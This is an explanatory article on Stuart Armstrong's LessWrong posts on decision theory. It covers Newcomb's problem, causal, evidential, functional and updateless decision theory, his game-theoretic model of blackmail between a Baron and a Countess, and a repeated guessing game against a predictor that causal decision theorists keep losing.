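# Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong posts on decision theory: "The blackmail equation", "Predictors exist" and ACDT

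## Newcomb's problem and the decision theories Armstrong compares

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her choice will bring about. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The theories Stuart Armstrong compares all keep this rule but differ in which probabilities they use. The difference becomes apparent when somebody has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction.

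Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher who used to work at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The OECD's page *Stuart Armstrong* credits him with the "value extrapolation" approach to AI alignment. His *Anthropic Decision Theory* sets out a decision theory for problems in which an agent must reason from the fact that she exists. It presents this theory as a special case of updateless and functional decision theory, both explained below, so he is not neutral about the theories he compares.

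The three posts appeared on LessWrong, the discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In "The blackmail equation" (2010), Armstrong presents Yudkowsky's model of blackmail, in which one player can vary his plan while the other takes it as fixed. Armstrong adds that the predictor in Newcomb's problem has the same advantage. "Predictors exist" (January 2020) describes a game that an agent following causal decision theory keeps losing because she cannot learn that her opponent predicts her. "ACDT", from the same month, modifies causal decision theory so that the agent can learn this.

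### One box or two

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Omega, LessWrong's usual name for an imaginary and very accurate predictor, has already predicted her choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would one-box.

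| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the predictor 99% accuracy and treat dollars as a direct measure of how much the agent values each outcome.

An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) asks which act would be the best news to hear she had taken, counting everything the act indicates about the world. News that she one-boxed would mean that Omega had very probably foreseen it and filled the box. News that she two-boxed would mean that the box was very probably empty. Her sums are:

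- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the one-box total as $999,000 when they discuss EDT, but give the correct $990,000 when they discuss their own theory.) With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The result also requires the agent to have some doubt about what she will do. If she is certain that she will two-box, one-boxing has probability zero for her, and she cannot work out what it would indicate.

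Causal decision theory (CDT) has the agent choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Her choice cannot reach back and change what Omega did, so the chance that the opaque box is full has to be the same number in both sums. Call it p:

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

For the causal agent, two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing, whatever the probability p that the box is full. The only difference between the two agents here is that the causal agent uses p for both choices, while the evidential agent used 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing.

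She can know that she follows CDT and will therefore two-box, and conclude that Omega predicted this, which puts p at about 0.01. She then expects $11,000 from taking both boxes and $10,000 from taking one. She thinks the million is almost certainly not there, and that leaving the $1,000 would not put it there.

### Cutting the links

A causal graph makes the causal agent's method easier to see. It is a diagram of facts joined by arrows, where an arrow shows that one fact depends on another. For Newcomb's problem four facts are enough: the agent's decision algorithm (the procedure by which she reaches a choice), her decision, Omega's prediction, and the money she ends up with. Two paths lead from the algorithm to the money:

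- decision algorithm → decision → money
- decision algorithm → prediction → money

The decision and the prediction match because both depend on the algorithm, which Omega studied and which the agent is now running, though no arrow joins them directly. Anyone who learns the decision therefore learns something about the algorithm, and through it about the prediction. The evidential agent relies on this inference when it reasons from its decision to the prediction.

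Before comparing acts, the causal agent deletes every arrow that leads into her decision, which here means the arrow from the algorithm. Judea Pearl, whose work on causation supplied the method, wrote this operation as "do". To evaluate do(one-box), she sets the decision to one-boxing, follows the arrows that lead out of it, and recalculates whatever they reach. They reach the money but not the prediction, which keeps the probability it had before. She then does the same for do(two-box) and finds her extra $1,000. Armstrong describes the same step in *ACDT* and notes that she keeps any information she gained through the deleted arrows. She can therefore be confident that the box is empty without treating one-boxing as a way to fill it.

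Deleting part of a correct diagram may look perverse, but there are cases where it gives the right answer. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, and a lesion causes people both to love smoking and, 99% of the time, to develop a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. The graph has the same shape as before, with the lesion where the algorithm was and the cancer where the prediction was, and the evidential agent's arithmetic carries over as well: she gives up smoking, since it would be bad news. The causal agent cuts the arrow from the lesion to her decision, sees that abstaining protects her from nothing, and smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with her. (They also think the example badly confused, since a population of evidential agents would contain no smokers and so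 no correlation to worry about, and they advise philosophers to drop it.)

The causal agent correctly chooses to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, but gets only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. The evidential agent usually gets the million, but refuses to smoke even though smoking is harmless in the lesion problem. The theories that came out of LessWrong are attempts to find a single rule that recommends both one-boxing and smoking.

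### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Yudkowsky's 2010 timeless decision theory (TDT) places the choice one step higher in the graph. The agent treats herself as choosing the output of her decision algorithm, wherever someone runs or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed its successor, functional decision theory (FDT). In their formulation, the agent asks of her own decision function, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?"

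On the graph, she applies "do" to the algorithm's output and leaves the arrows below it unchanged. Setting the output to "one box" changes the decision and, with 99% reliability, the prediction. She calculates $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, the same totals as the evidential agent, but without treating her act as evidence. This difference matters in the lesion problem, where she smokes because the lesion does not model her reasoning and so no arrow runs from her algorithm to the cancer.

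Yudkowsky and Soares explain the link between the agent and the predictor without any signal travelling back in time. They compare the two to working calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly showing a different total while the other still shows 7336. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two things have it when they depend on the same function, so imagining that the function gives a different answer means imagining that both change.

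Before an agent can use FDT, someone has to draw its graph. Pearl showed how to work out causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody had done the same for arrows that stand for logical dependence, so Yudkowsky and Soares supply the agent with a correct graph. They call finding such a method perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. There is also no settled account of how to reason from the mathematically impossible hypotheticals that FDT uses, such as supposing that an algorithm outputs "two boxes" when it in fact outputs "one box".

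### Choosing a policy

Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. He wrote it partly because Yudkowsky had not yet published TDT. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X (all the AI's memories and sensory data) and returns an output. The world is a program, or a set of candidate programs, that contains S. For each possible output, the agent works out how those programs would run if S returned it on input X, then picks the output that leads to the runs it values most. Newcomb's problem becomes a program that calls S twice, once when Omega makes its prediction and once when the agent chooses which boxes to take. Changing S's output changes both the prediction and the choice, to the degree that Omega's imitation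 of S is accurate.

An ordinary agent who sees X discards every possibility that conflicts with X and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. Dai's theory is "updateless" because his agent skips this step. She uses X to identify which output she is choosing, but keeps the programs at the weights they had at the start. In his first example, the counterfactual mugging, she hands over $100 because Omega would have paid her a reward if a coin had landed the other way.

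Dai's first version picks the output for each input separately, and he later found a fault in it, which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates with a coin. The agent sees how the coin landed and asks for either $10 or $20. Someone also simulates what she would have asked for had it landed the other way, and she gets nothing unless the two requests agree. An agent who chooses one output at a time may ask for $10, if she expects her counterpart to do so. The repair is to choose a whole policy, a rule that gives a response to every possible observation, and the policy "ask for $20 either way" plainly beats the rest. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the repaired version as a formula. For each policy f,

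EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its value to her. She finds the best policy before looking at any input, and from then on only looks up what it prescribes.

On the Newcomb graph, this means setting what the algorithm would do in every situation. The graph is a convenience here, since Dai prefers to condition on the choice, as EDT does, and to avoid causal diagrams. In the standard problem the agent observes nothing useful before choosing, so her only policies are to take one box or to take both, and she takes one box for an expected $990,000.

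Make both boxes transparent and the policies come apart from the acts. Omega now fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000. Suppose she does see the million. The causal agent takes both boxes, and so does the evidential agent, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and there is nothing left to infer. An updateless agent compares policies as they looked at the outset:

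- Leave the $1,000 if the other box is full, take both if it is empty: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both whatever she sees: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The agent leaves the $1,000 even though she can see the million. An FDT agent does the same in Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment, because an observation changes which output she is choosing but does not make her discard the other branch. Their equations select one response at a time, but they say in a footnote that they prefer a version that selects policies. That puts FDT close to UDT, but Armstrong groups it with TDT in his 2020 posts because he considered FDT still "somewhat undefined".

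### The case for taking both boxes

Armstrong granted in 2020 that many people do not regard two-boxing as a mistake. They have a serious argument. Omega has left by the time the agent chooses, so her choice cannot change whether the opaque box is full or empty. Either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would tell her to take both, whatever the friend saw.

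Causal decision theorists agree that one-boxers end up richer, but say this is because Omega put a million dollars in front of them. The two-boxer had only $1,000 in front of her and took all of it. On this view, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the philosopher James Joyce among others, the problem rewards irrationality, and doing badly in it is no evidence of bad reasoning. A causal theorist would still bind herself to one-box if she could do so before Omega made its prediction, because that would help cause the million to be there. This is consistent with her view, since binding herself after the prediction would have no such effect.

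Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Omega rewards people for what it predicts they will do, not for how they reason, and that anyone can take one box. They also deny that the column-by-column comparison is neutral, since it changes the act while holding the prediction fixed, and whether to do that is the whole dispute. The second reply seems right, but a similar objection applies to ranking theories by how rich their followers become. That ranking compares people who faced different boxes, and causal decision theorists never accepted it as the test. Many philosophers still agree with them. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* partly to explain why he thinks the paper's account is wrong.

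## The Baron and the Countess: "The blackmail equation"

Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the Baron in Armstrong's 2010 post *The Blackmail Equation* gains by predicting well, because he is blackmailing the person whose choice he predicts. Armstrong wrote the post with help from Yudkowsky, who had presented this model of blackmail at a workshop of the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation he co-founded.

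Baron Chastity and the Countess of Rectitude are having an affair. The Baron threatens to reveal it unless she pays him. Each would lose 100 units of utility if he revealed it, and a payment would move 10 units from her to him. If she doesn't pay and he stays quiet, both get 0.

The Countess can pay or refuse. The Baron chooses one of four tactics, each a plan for what he will do in either case. In each pair below, his payoff comes first.

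| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she refuses | Her best reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: tell only if she refuses | (10, −10) | (−100, −100) | Pay | (10, −10) |
| Anti-blackmail: tell only if she pays | (−90, −110) | (0, 0) | Refuse | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth: tell either way | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) | Refuse | (−100, −100) |
| Not-a-word: keep quiet either way | (10, −10) | (0, 0) | Refuse | (0, 0) |

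To choose a tactic, the Baron has to predict the Countess, who is trying to predict him. He avoids the apparent infinite regress by assuming, whenever he considers a tactic, that she will know he has adopted it.

The Baron first considers anti-blackmail. The Countess would lose 110 by paying and nothing by refusing, so she refuses and both get 0. If he is a blabbermouth, he will expose her whatever she does, so she keeps her 10 and both lose 100. Not-a-word gives her no reason to pay, and both get 0 again. Only blackmail gives her a reason to pay, because she loses 10 if she pays and 100 if she refuses. She pays and he gains 10, the most he can get from any tactic, so he blackmails her.

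The Baron never has to carry out the threat, so it does not matter how much carrying it out would hurt him. Armstrong has him also promise to sell his children into slavery and burn his palace, which would work equally well as long as he could commit to it.

The difficulty lies in commitment. If the Countess refuses and the Baron is free to reconsider, telling would leave him 100 worse off and silence would leave him no worse off, so he keeps quiet. A Countess who foresees this never pays. One commenter complained that committing to something you would clearly rather not do is extremely hard, and that Armstrong had assumed away most of the problem. The complaint is fair, because the model explains who wins once somebody can commit but not how anybody becomes able to.

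### Superior epistemic vantage

Armstrong says the Baron must act after the Countess, so that only he can respond to the other's choice. He must also be able to commit to a tactic, and she must believe him. Armstrong then restates these conditions for two rational AIs that have exchanged source code. The first can choose only whether to pay, while the second can make its action depend on that choice. The first must treat the second's tactic as a fact it cannot influence, and the second must know this.

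Yudkowsky calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The Baron can consider different tactics, such as being a blabbermouth, and see how the Countess would respond to each, while she takes his tactic as fixed and only asks how to respond to it.

Two players cannot both have this advantage over each other. The Baron has it only if the Countess takes his tactic as given. To have it over him, she would need to consider how his tactic would change in response to hers, so she could not take it as given. Armstrong first argued that two such players would get stuck in an infinite loop, but withdrew the claim because it holds only for certain naive algorithms. He admits in a footnote that his conditions are stricter than necessary. The Countess may speculate about other things the Baron might do, and may even have a dozen other options, as long as both players know that none of this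 will affect her choice.

A commenter thought "epistemic" was the wrong word, because the Baron's advantage lies in what he can do, not in what he knows. Armstrong's own programs support this, since the Countess pays even though each player predicts the other correctly.

### The two programs

The Baron's program takes the Countess's source code as input. It first checks that she would treat his behaviour as fixed. It then runs her program once with each of his four tactics as input and picks the tactic that gives him the best outcome.

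The Countess's program takes the Baron's source code and a fact about the world, X. It has three steps:

1. If X implies the Baron's tactic, accept that tactic as fixed.
2. If it does not, run the Baron's program until it produces a tactic, and accept that one.
3. Work out the results of paying and refusing against this tactic, and choose the better.

Suppose the Countess begins with no information about the Baron's tactic. Her program runs his, and his runs hers four times. Each of these runs is given a tactic, so it goes straight to step 3 and returns "pay" or "refuse" without running the Baron's program again. The Baron's program compares the four answers and returns "blackmail". Her original run then reaches step 3, and she pays.

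Armstrong warns that the programs perform badly against other kinds of player and may loop forever. Two players who both ran the Countess's program with nothing useful in X would loop, because each would start by running the other and neither would reach step 3. The Baron would also loop if he met a Countess who ignored the tactic he supplied and simulated him anyway. The check at the start of his program should prevent that, but Armstrong does not explain how the Baron carries it out or what he does if she fails it.

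### The Archduke and Omega

The Countess's brother, the Archduke of Respectability, can threaten the Baron on her behalf. He will shoot the Baron for choosing blackmail or blabbermouth, and leave him alone for either of the other tactics. This works if the Archduke has the superior vantage over the Baron, who must then take the Archduke's threat as fixed, just as the Countess took the Baron's.

In an earlier version of the post, the Archduke threatened to shoot the Baron only if he revealed the affair. A commenter pointed out that the Countess would have to know about this threat for it to prevent the blackmail. If she did not, the Baron could still blackmail her, she would still pay, and the Baron would not be shot because he had revealed nothing.

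Armstrong gives Omega the same position in Newcomb's problem as the Baron has in the blackmail. Omega makes the contents of the box depend on your choice, but you cannot make your choice depend on whether Omega adopts this tactic. You have to accept the tactic and then choose, which Armstrong treats as the same kind of choice the Countess faces. Being on the weaker side need not be bad, since Omega uses its advantage to offer you a million, while the Baron uses his to extract 10 from the Countess.

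### A Countess who never pays

Now suppose the Countess will refuse whatever the Baron does, and he knows it. He would lose 100 under blackmail or blabbermouth, but nothing under anti-blackmail or not-a-word, since under those he keeps quiet when she refuses. So he keeps quiet and both get 0, which is 10 better for her than paying.

A user called FAWS asked why the Countess could not have committed to this in advance. One reply was that whoever commits first wins. If the Baron has already committed, she expects him to carry out the threat, and she would only lose 100 by vowing to refuse. Another commenter denied that "first" means anything here, arguing that the Countess's source code already determines what she will do in every situation. She therefore cannot add a commitment later, and can only discover what she would do and let others know.

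FAWS replied that having committed first amounts to acting as though you had. On this view, a Countess who wishes she had bound herself to refuse should refuse, and a Baron who reads her program will see that she would. She reasons much like an updateless agent, following the policy that looked best before any threat arrived. But the Baron can use the same argument to justify carrying out his threat. One commenter foresaw an arms race in which the Countess vows to publish the affair herself if he blackmails her, he vows to blackmail her regardless, and eventually one of them gives way or both are miserable.

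Yudkowsky also objected to Armstrong's first version, in which the Countess had no way of raising herself to the superior vantage. He wrote that the workshop had concluded only that blackmail works on a Countess designed in a particular way, and that she might instead just decide not to pay. Armstrong removed the passage but defended the narrower claim that a Countess who really treats the Baron's tactic as fixed cannot stop doing so, because if she could, she would not have been treating it as fixed. Both claims are right, because they are about Countesses with different designs.

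The rule Yudkowsky favoured was "respond to offers, not to threats". Armstrong answered that nobody yet had an algorithm that reliably did this.

Another commenter pointed out that the philosopher Derek Parfit had already discussed this problem in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit defines a threat as a claim that someone will do X if you do Y, where X would leave both of you worse off. He favours ignoring threats and keeping promises in a world where everyone can see how everyone else is disposed to act. But he does not conclude that ignoring a threat is always rational. In one example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that no threat can influence him. Parfit considers it rational to take the drug, even though the man then behaves very irrationally.

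### Refusing with the letter in hand

Yudkowsky and Soares reject that distinction. In their "mechanical blackmail" problem, a blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. The blackmailer predicts perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the agent will pay. The agent receives a letter saying that the program is running.

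A causal or evidential agent pays, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses even after she gets the letter, because if her decision function returns "pay", she will almost certainly get the letter and lose $1,000, while if it returns "refuse", she will almost certainly never get the letter.

The victim has the superior vantage in this problem because the set-up lets her vary her policy and has the blackmailer respond to it. If the blackmailer threatened everyone regardless of what they would do, refusing would not prevent the threat and an FDT agent would pay, as Heighn accepts while defending the theory in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*.

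An FDT agent can also refuse a blackmailer who makes mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 demand. Once the error rate rises above 0.1%, paying is cheaper and she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110. They probably meant 0.11%.)

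In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz lowers the demand to $1. You face ruin, you can prevent it for a dollar, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse are rarely blackmailed, because you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. A commenter, James, replied that FDT does pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed, but said his objection still applies if the blackmailer is sufficiently reliable. If ruin would cost you $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only when the blackmailer misjudges fewer than one refuser in a million.

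Some replies in the LessWrong discussion *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)* dismiss Schwarz's blackmail case as logically impossible, arguing that nobody blackmails an FDT agent. That would hold if the blackmailer predicted perfectly, but Schwarz's blackmailer is only very reliable.

A more interesting reply, from a user called dxu, was that the "you" in the story might be either the real person or the hypothetical person whose response the blackmailer is predicting. On this view, if you refuse, you are very probably the hypothetical one, and your refusal keeps the real one from receiving a threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Another commenter noticed that if blackmailers created conscious simulations of their victims, a causal agent who cared about the real person might refuse too, because she would think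 she might be the simulation, whose answer affects what the blackmailer does. In that case the argument would not favour FDT over CDT.

Heighn's defence relies on how rarely the blackmailer targets someone who would refuse. He was answering the user omnizoid, in whose example the blackmailer has a one in a googol (10^100) chance of choosing such a person. Being almost certain to lose $1 is much worse than a one in a googol chance of losing $1,000,000, so Heighn would rather be the agent who refuses. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid replied that this answers the wrong question, because decision theory is about what it is rational to do, not what kind of agent you would like to be.

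Schwarz had already conceded that people blackmail known FDT agents less often, and that an engineer designing a selfish agent for a world like ours might do well to choose FDT. The frequency argument shows that refusing is a good policy, but this does not refute Schwarz, who denies that an act is rational just because it belongs to a good policy.

He also thinks a causal agent could get the same benefit from having some pride. In Armstrong's game, the Countess loses 10 by paying the blackmailer and 100 by refusing. If humiliation added more than 90 to her loss from paying, she would refuse without a new decision theory, and the Baron would leave her alone. James objected that this blurs the difference between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them. Adding pride does change what the Countess wants, so it cannot show what she should have done when she only wanted to avoid exposure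 and keep her money.

### Telling extortion from trade

An agent who refuses threats but accepts offers has to be able to tell them apart, and the payoffs alone are not enough to do this. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that the two sides in an extortion are in effect agreeing on a price for not carrying out the threat, and that a deal, like a trade, leaves both better off than the worst outcome.

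Armstrong brought back the Baron and the Countess in a comic story in 2013 to show how hard it is to say what counts as blackmail. The Baron gives some embarrassing letters to an Acolyte, with orders to publish them unless the Countess hands over a vase. This looks like plain blackmail, because the Baron does something that would hurt him purely to force her to give him what he wants. Then a servant breaks the vase, so she cannot comply, and the Acolyte publishes the letters anyway. The Baron had committed himself without considering that she might be unable to hand over the vase.

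Next he buys a winged sandal he has no use for, because she owns the other one and will pay a high price to complete the pair. She would prefer that he didn't, and the purchase makes sense only if she buys the sandal from him. It meets the same definition of blackmail, though most people would call it commerce. His vow not to sell the sandal for less than 20 pieces of silver, when it cost him 19.98, also meets the definition.

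Armstrong later tried to separate the cases by comparing them with a "default point", the outcome if nobody makes a threat. His conditions for extortion are:

- The extorter likes the victim's surrender best.
- The victim prefers the default to surrendering.
- Carrying out the threat is worse for the extorter than either the default or backing down.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

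The last condition is meant to exclude ordinary hard bargaining, where a seller who walks away leaves the buyer where she started. The Baron's blackmail meets all four conditions if the default is (0, 0).

But people often disagree about the default. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. And if one person has all the food and another has all the water, both will die unless they trade, but it is not clear that their deaths should count as the default. In *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010), Vladimir Nesov considered defining the default by how few resources each side uses to influence the other, but said he could not see clearly how.

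A commenter on Armstrong's model suggested asking how the victim's reputation affects her. She is better off if others know that she refuses extortion and accepts trades. By this test the Baron's threat is extortion, since the Countess gets 0 instead of −10 if he knows she will refuse.

This changes when the Baron has other victims. Armstrong's 2014 post *Blackmail, continued* gives the example of American prosecutors, who threaten defendants with enormous sentences to get them to settle for a lesser charge. To keep the threat credible, prosecutors occasionally have to go to trial against a defendant who refuses, and win a very harsh sentence.

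Armstrong developed the argument in 2020 with the example of an extorter with twenty targets. If one refuses, punishing that one shows the other nineteen that the extorter is serious, so he may even hope that somebody will refuse. With the Baron's payoffs, he would lose 100 by exposing one person, but he would collect 190 if that persuaded the other nineteen to pay 10 each. He would no longer need a special power to commit himself, because carrying out the threat would be profitable.

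Armstrong contrasts this with a negotiator who threatens to wreck a deal unless he gets better terms. If he carries out the threat, his reputation makes other people less willing to deal with him. The incentives also change when many potential extorters share a single target, such as a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. Giving in would encourage the others, and an extorter who carries out his threat has no other targets to impress. A policy of never paying therefore protects the Countess best when she is the only person the Baron can blackmail.

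## A game against a predictor: "Predictors exist"

Newcomb's problem has not settled the argument over causal decision theory (CDT), because many people think that taking both boxes is right. Armstrong wanted a case where the CDT agent's behaviour was more clearly bad, and which was easier to grasp than Death in Damascus, a problem in which CDT cannot settle on a choice. In that problem, you meet Death in Damascus, and he says he has an appointment with you tomorrow. You can stay or flee to Aleppo. His appointment book is never wrong about where you will be, so as soon as you settle on one city you have a reason to prefer the other. You expect to die in either, which makes it hard to say what a better theory would have you do.

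In "Predictors exist", Armstrong gives the agent a safe way out. She plays against Omega and can say "zero", say "one", or leave. Leaving ends the game and costs her nothing. If she says a number, Omega compares it with the number it predicted:

- If they match, she loses 1 unit of utility and the game repeats.
- If they differ, she gains 3 and the game ends.

Omega can make its prediction after she answers, and even after seeing her answer, as long as it does not use that knowledge. Armstrong considers this enough for CDT to assume that her answer does not cause the prediction.

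An agent who follows EDT or FDT would realise after a few rounds that she cannot trick Omega and would leave, but the causal agent keeps playing.

### What a round is worth

Let p be the probability that the causal agent gives to Omega having predicted "zero". Her estimates are:

- Say "one": 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1
- Say "zero": 3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p

The two estimates always add up to 2, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Leaving is worth 0, so whatever she believes about the prediction, one of the numbers looks better than leaving.

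Suppose that Omega predicts correctly with probability q, whichever number she says. A round then has an expected value of 3(1 − q) − q = 3 − 4q, which is negative if Omega is more than 75% accurate. If she plays until she wins, she first loses q/(1 − q) rounds on average, so the whole game has an expected value of 3 − q/(1 − q). Armstrong does not work out these figures, but they show how far off her estimate can be.

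| Omega's accuracy | Value of one round | Value of playing until she wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1 | +2 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.6 | −6 |
| 99% | −0.96 | −96 |
| 100% | −1 | She never wins |

Her minimum estimate of +1 would be correct if Omega were guessing at random.

Armstrong's +1 counts only the current round, which weakens his claim that a causal agent plays for ever. CDT lets her forecast her own later choices like any other events, so she can foresee her losses if she looks ahead. Suppose Omega is 90% accurate and she expects to keep playing until she wins. If she fails this round, she loses 1 now and another 6 on average later. At p = 1/2, playing is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 7 = −2, so she leaves. But if she expects to leave after this round, she can lose only 1, so she plays. To stay for ever, she has to ignore the later rounds or keep believing that this one will be her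 last. A one-round version avoids the problem.

### Can she learn that Omega predicts her?

Armstrong goes too far in writing that the causal agent, who can accept that Omega predicts other people perfectly, "can never learn" that it is good at predicting her. Under CDT, she can still conclude after losing fifty rounds in a row that Omega will probably match her again. She might give a 49.5% chance to both of them choosing "zero", 49.5% to both choosing "one", and 0.5% to each kind of mismatch. She would then be 99% sure of losing if she plays.

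However, CDT compares her answers using only the total probability that these beliefs assign to Omega having predicted "zero", which is 50%. It therefore gives each answer an even chance of winning and a value of +1, so she cannot use her knowledge that Omega can predict her.

One of Armstrong's readers asked whether CDT requires an agent to believe that the past has no influence on her will. Another replied "sorta, yes", since CDT can be read as assuming that kind of free will. On the more charitable reading, a causal theorist doesn't believe in such free will but thinks it rational to choose as if she did.

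Another commenter thought Armstrong was blaming CDT for a bad model of the world, when it isn't a decision theory's job to build one. In the commenter's account, the agent leans towards "one", realises that Omega will have foreseen this, switches to "zero", and hits the same problem. Eventually she gives up trying to predict Omega and walks away. Armstrong answered that CDT has an accurate map of the world and then breaks it. The agent would do better with an inaccurate map on which her answer caused the prediction, which is roughly what ACDT gives her.

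Armstrong's reply is right, though it contradicts his claim that she can't learn. The commenter also gives her no good reason to leave. She may be unable to settle on a value for p, but at every value, one of the answers looks better than leaving. After reading some of the literature, the commenter accepted that the game works against CDT as it is usually defined, but maintained that it would not work against a more sensible version.

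### The Adversarial Offer

Another commenter mentioned that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer were working on something similar, and Oesterheld agreed that their problem was "structurally essentially the same". *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls their problem the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. The buyer and seller both believe her prediction is 75% accurate, and he has no way of choosing at random that she can't predict.

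If he buys a box, there is only a 25% chance that it contains money. On average he loses $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so he should keep his dollar, as EDT advises.

Under CDT, the buyer should buy a box. The seller always fills at least one box because the buyer can't buy both, so the probabilities the buyer assigns to each box containing money must add up to at least 1. At least one of these probabilities must be 1/2 or more, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box. After paying, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

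This answers a common defence of two-boxing. Causal theorists say the two-boxer does as well as she can with what Omega has put in front of her, but here the buyer can refuse and lose nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that any theory can do badly in a problem that rewards people for following a different one, but that this doesn't explain why someone would pay to lose money.

Some of Armstrong's readers thought such cases were too contrived to matter. Others replied that people constantly act on guesses about what someone else will do, and that these guesses don't have to be perfect to cause problems. A commenter on Oesterheld's online announcement of the paper gave the everyday example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which you win $6 or lose $5 against an opponent who is slightly better than chance at guessing your move. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors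 program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

The seller can also profit with less than 75% accuracy. If she predicts the buyer's choice correctly 55% of the time, she can lower the prize to $2.10. He still expects to gain at least 5 cents from one of the boxes, but he loses 5.5 cents on average. Any advantage over chance is enough if she sets the prize correctly. She also has a reason to look for customers who follow CDT, so the rarity of such offers today is a weak defence of CDT.

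### Choosing at random

The agent could avoid all this by tossing a coin. If Omega can't predict the coin, she wins half her rounds, and playing really is worth +1 a round. But CDT never gives her a reason to prefer the coin. It values a toss at the average value of her two answers, which is always 1, and the better answer is worth at least as much. When p is exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, so she may toss the coin or follow a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, that Omega can predict.

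The seller can also discourage randomising. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's variants, she watches for a coin toss and empties both boxes if she sees one. Choosing a box by coin toss would then cause the buyer to lose about $1, so under CDT he should not do it. He picks a box without the coin and is back in the original problem.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a causal agent may end up randomising without meaning to. He considers a problem in which a participant takes one or two boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. She presses a button to switch a display between "1" and "2", and the number it shows at an unknown deadline becomes her choice of how many boxes to take. If she uses CDT to plan both stages, each tentative choice makes the other look better, so she keeps pressing the button and her final choice is effectively random.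 Neal concludes that forbidding her to randomise amounts to forbidding her to use CDT, and that nobody could set up this problem without some fantastic technology, such as a detailed simulation of her thoughts. He asks whether the Adversarial Offer is impossible for the same reason, but leaves the question open.

To extend the argument, he would have to show that causal agents are completely unpredictable, because the seller can profit from the slightest advantage. A nervous person with a button might be that unpredictable, but a deterministic program whose code the seller has read is not. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to say that such a program cannot follow CDT.

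### Waiting for a stable choice

The commenter who blamed the agent's model of the world was thinking of a version of CDT that requires choices to be ratifiable. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent once she takes into account that she is making it. Armstrong's game has no ratifiable choice. If the agent knows she will say "zero" or knows she will say "one", she expects Omega to have predicted it and would rather say the other number. If she decides to leave, saying one of the numbers still looks better.

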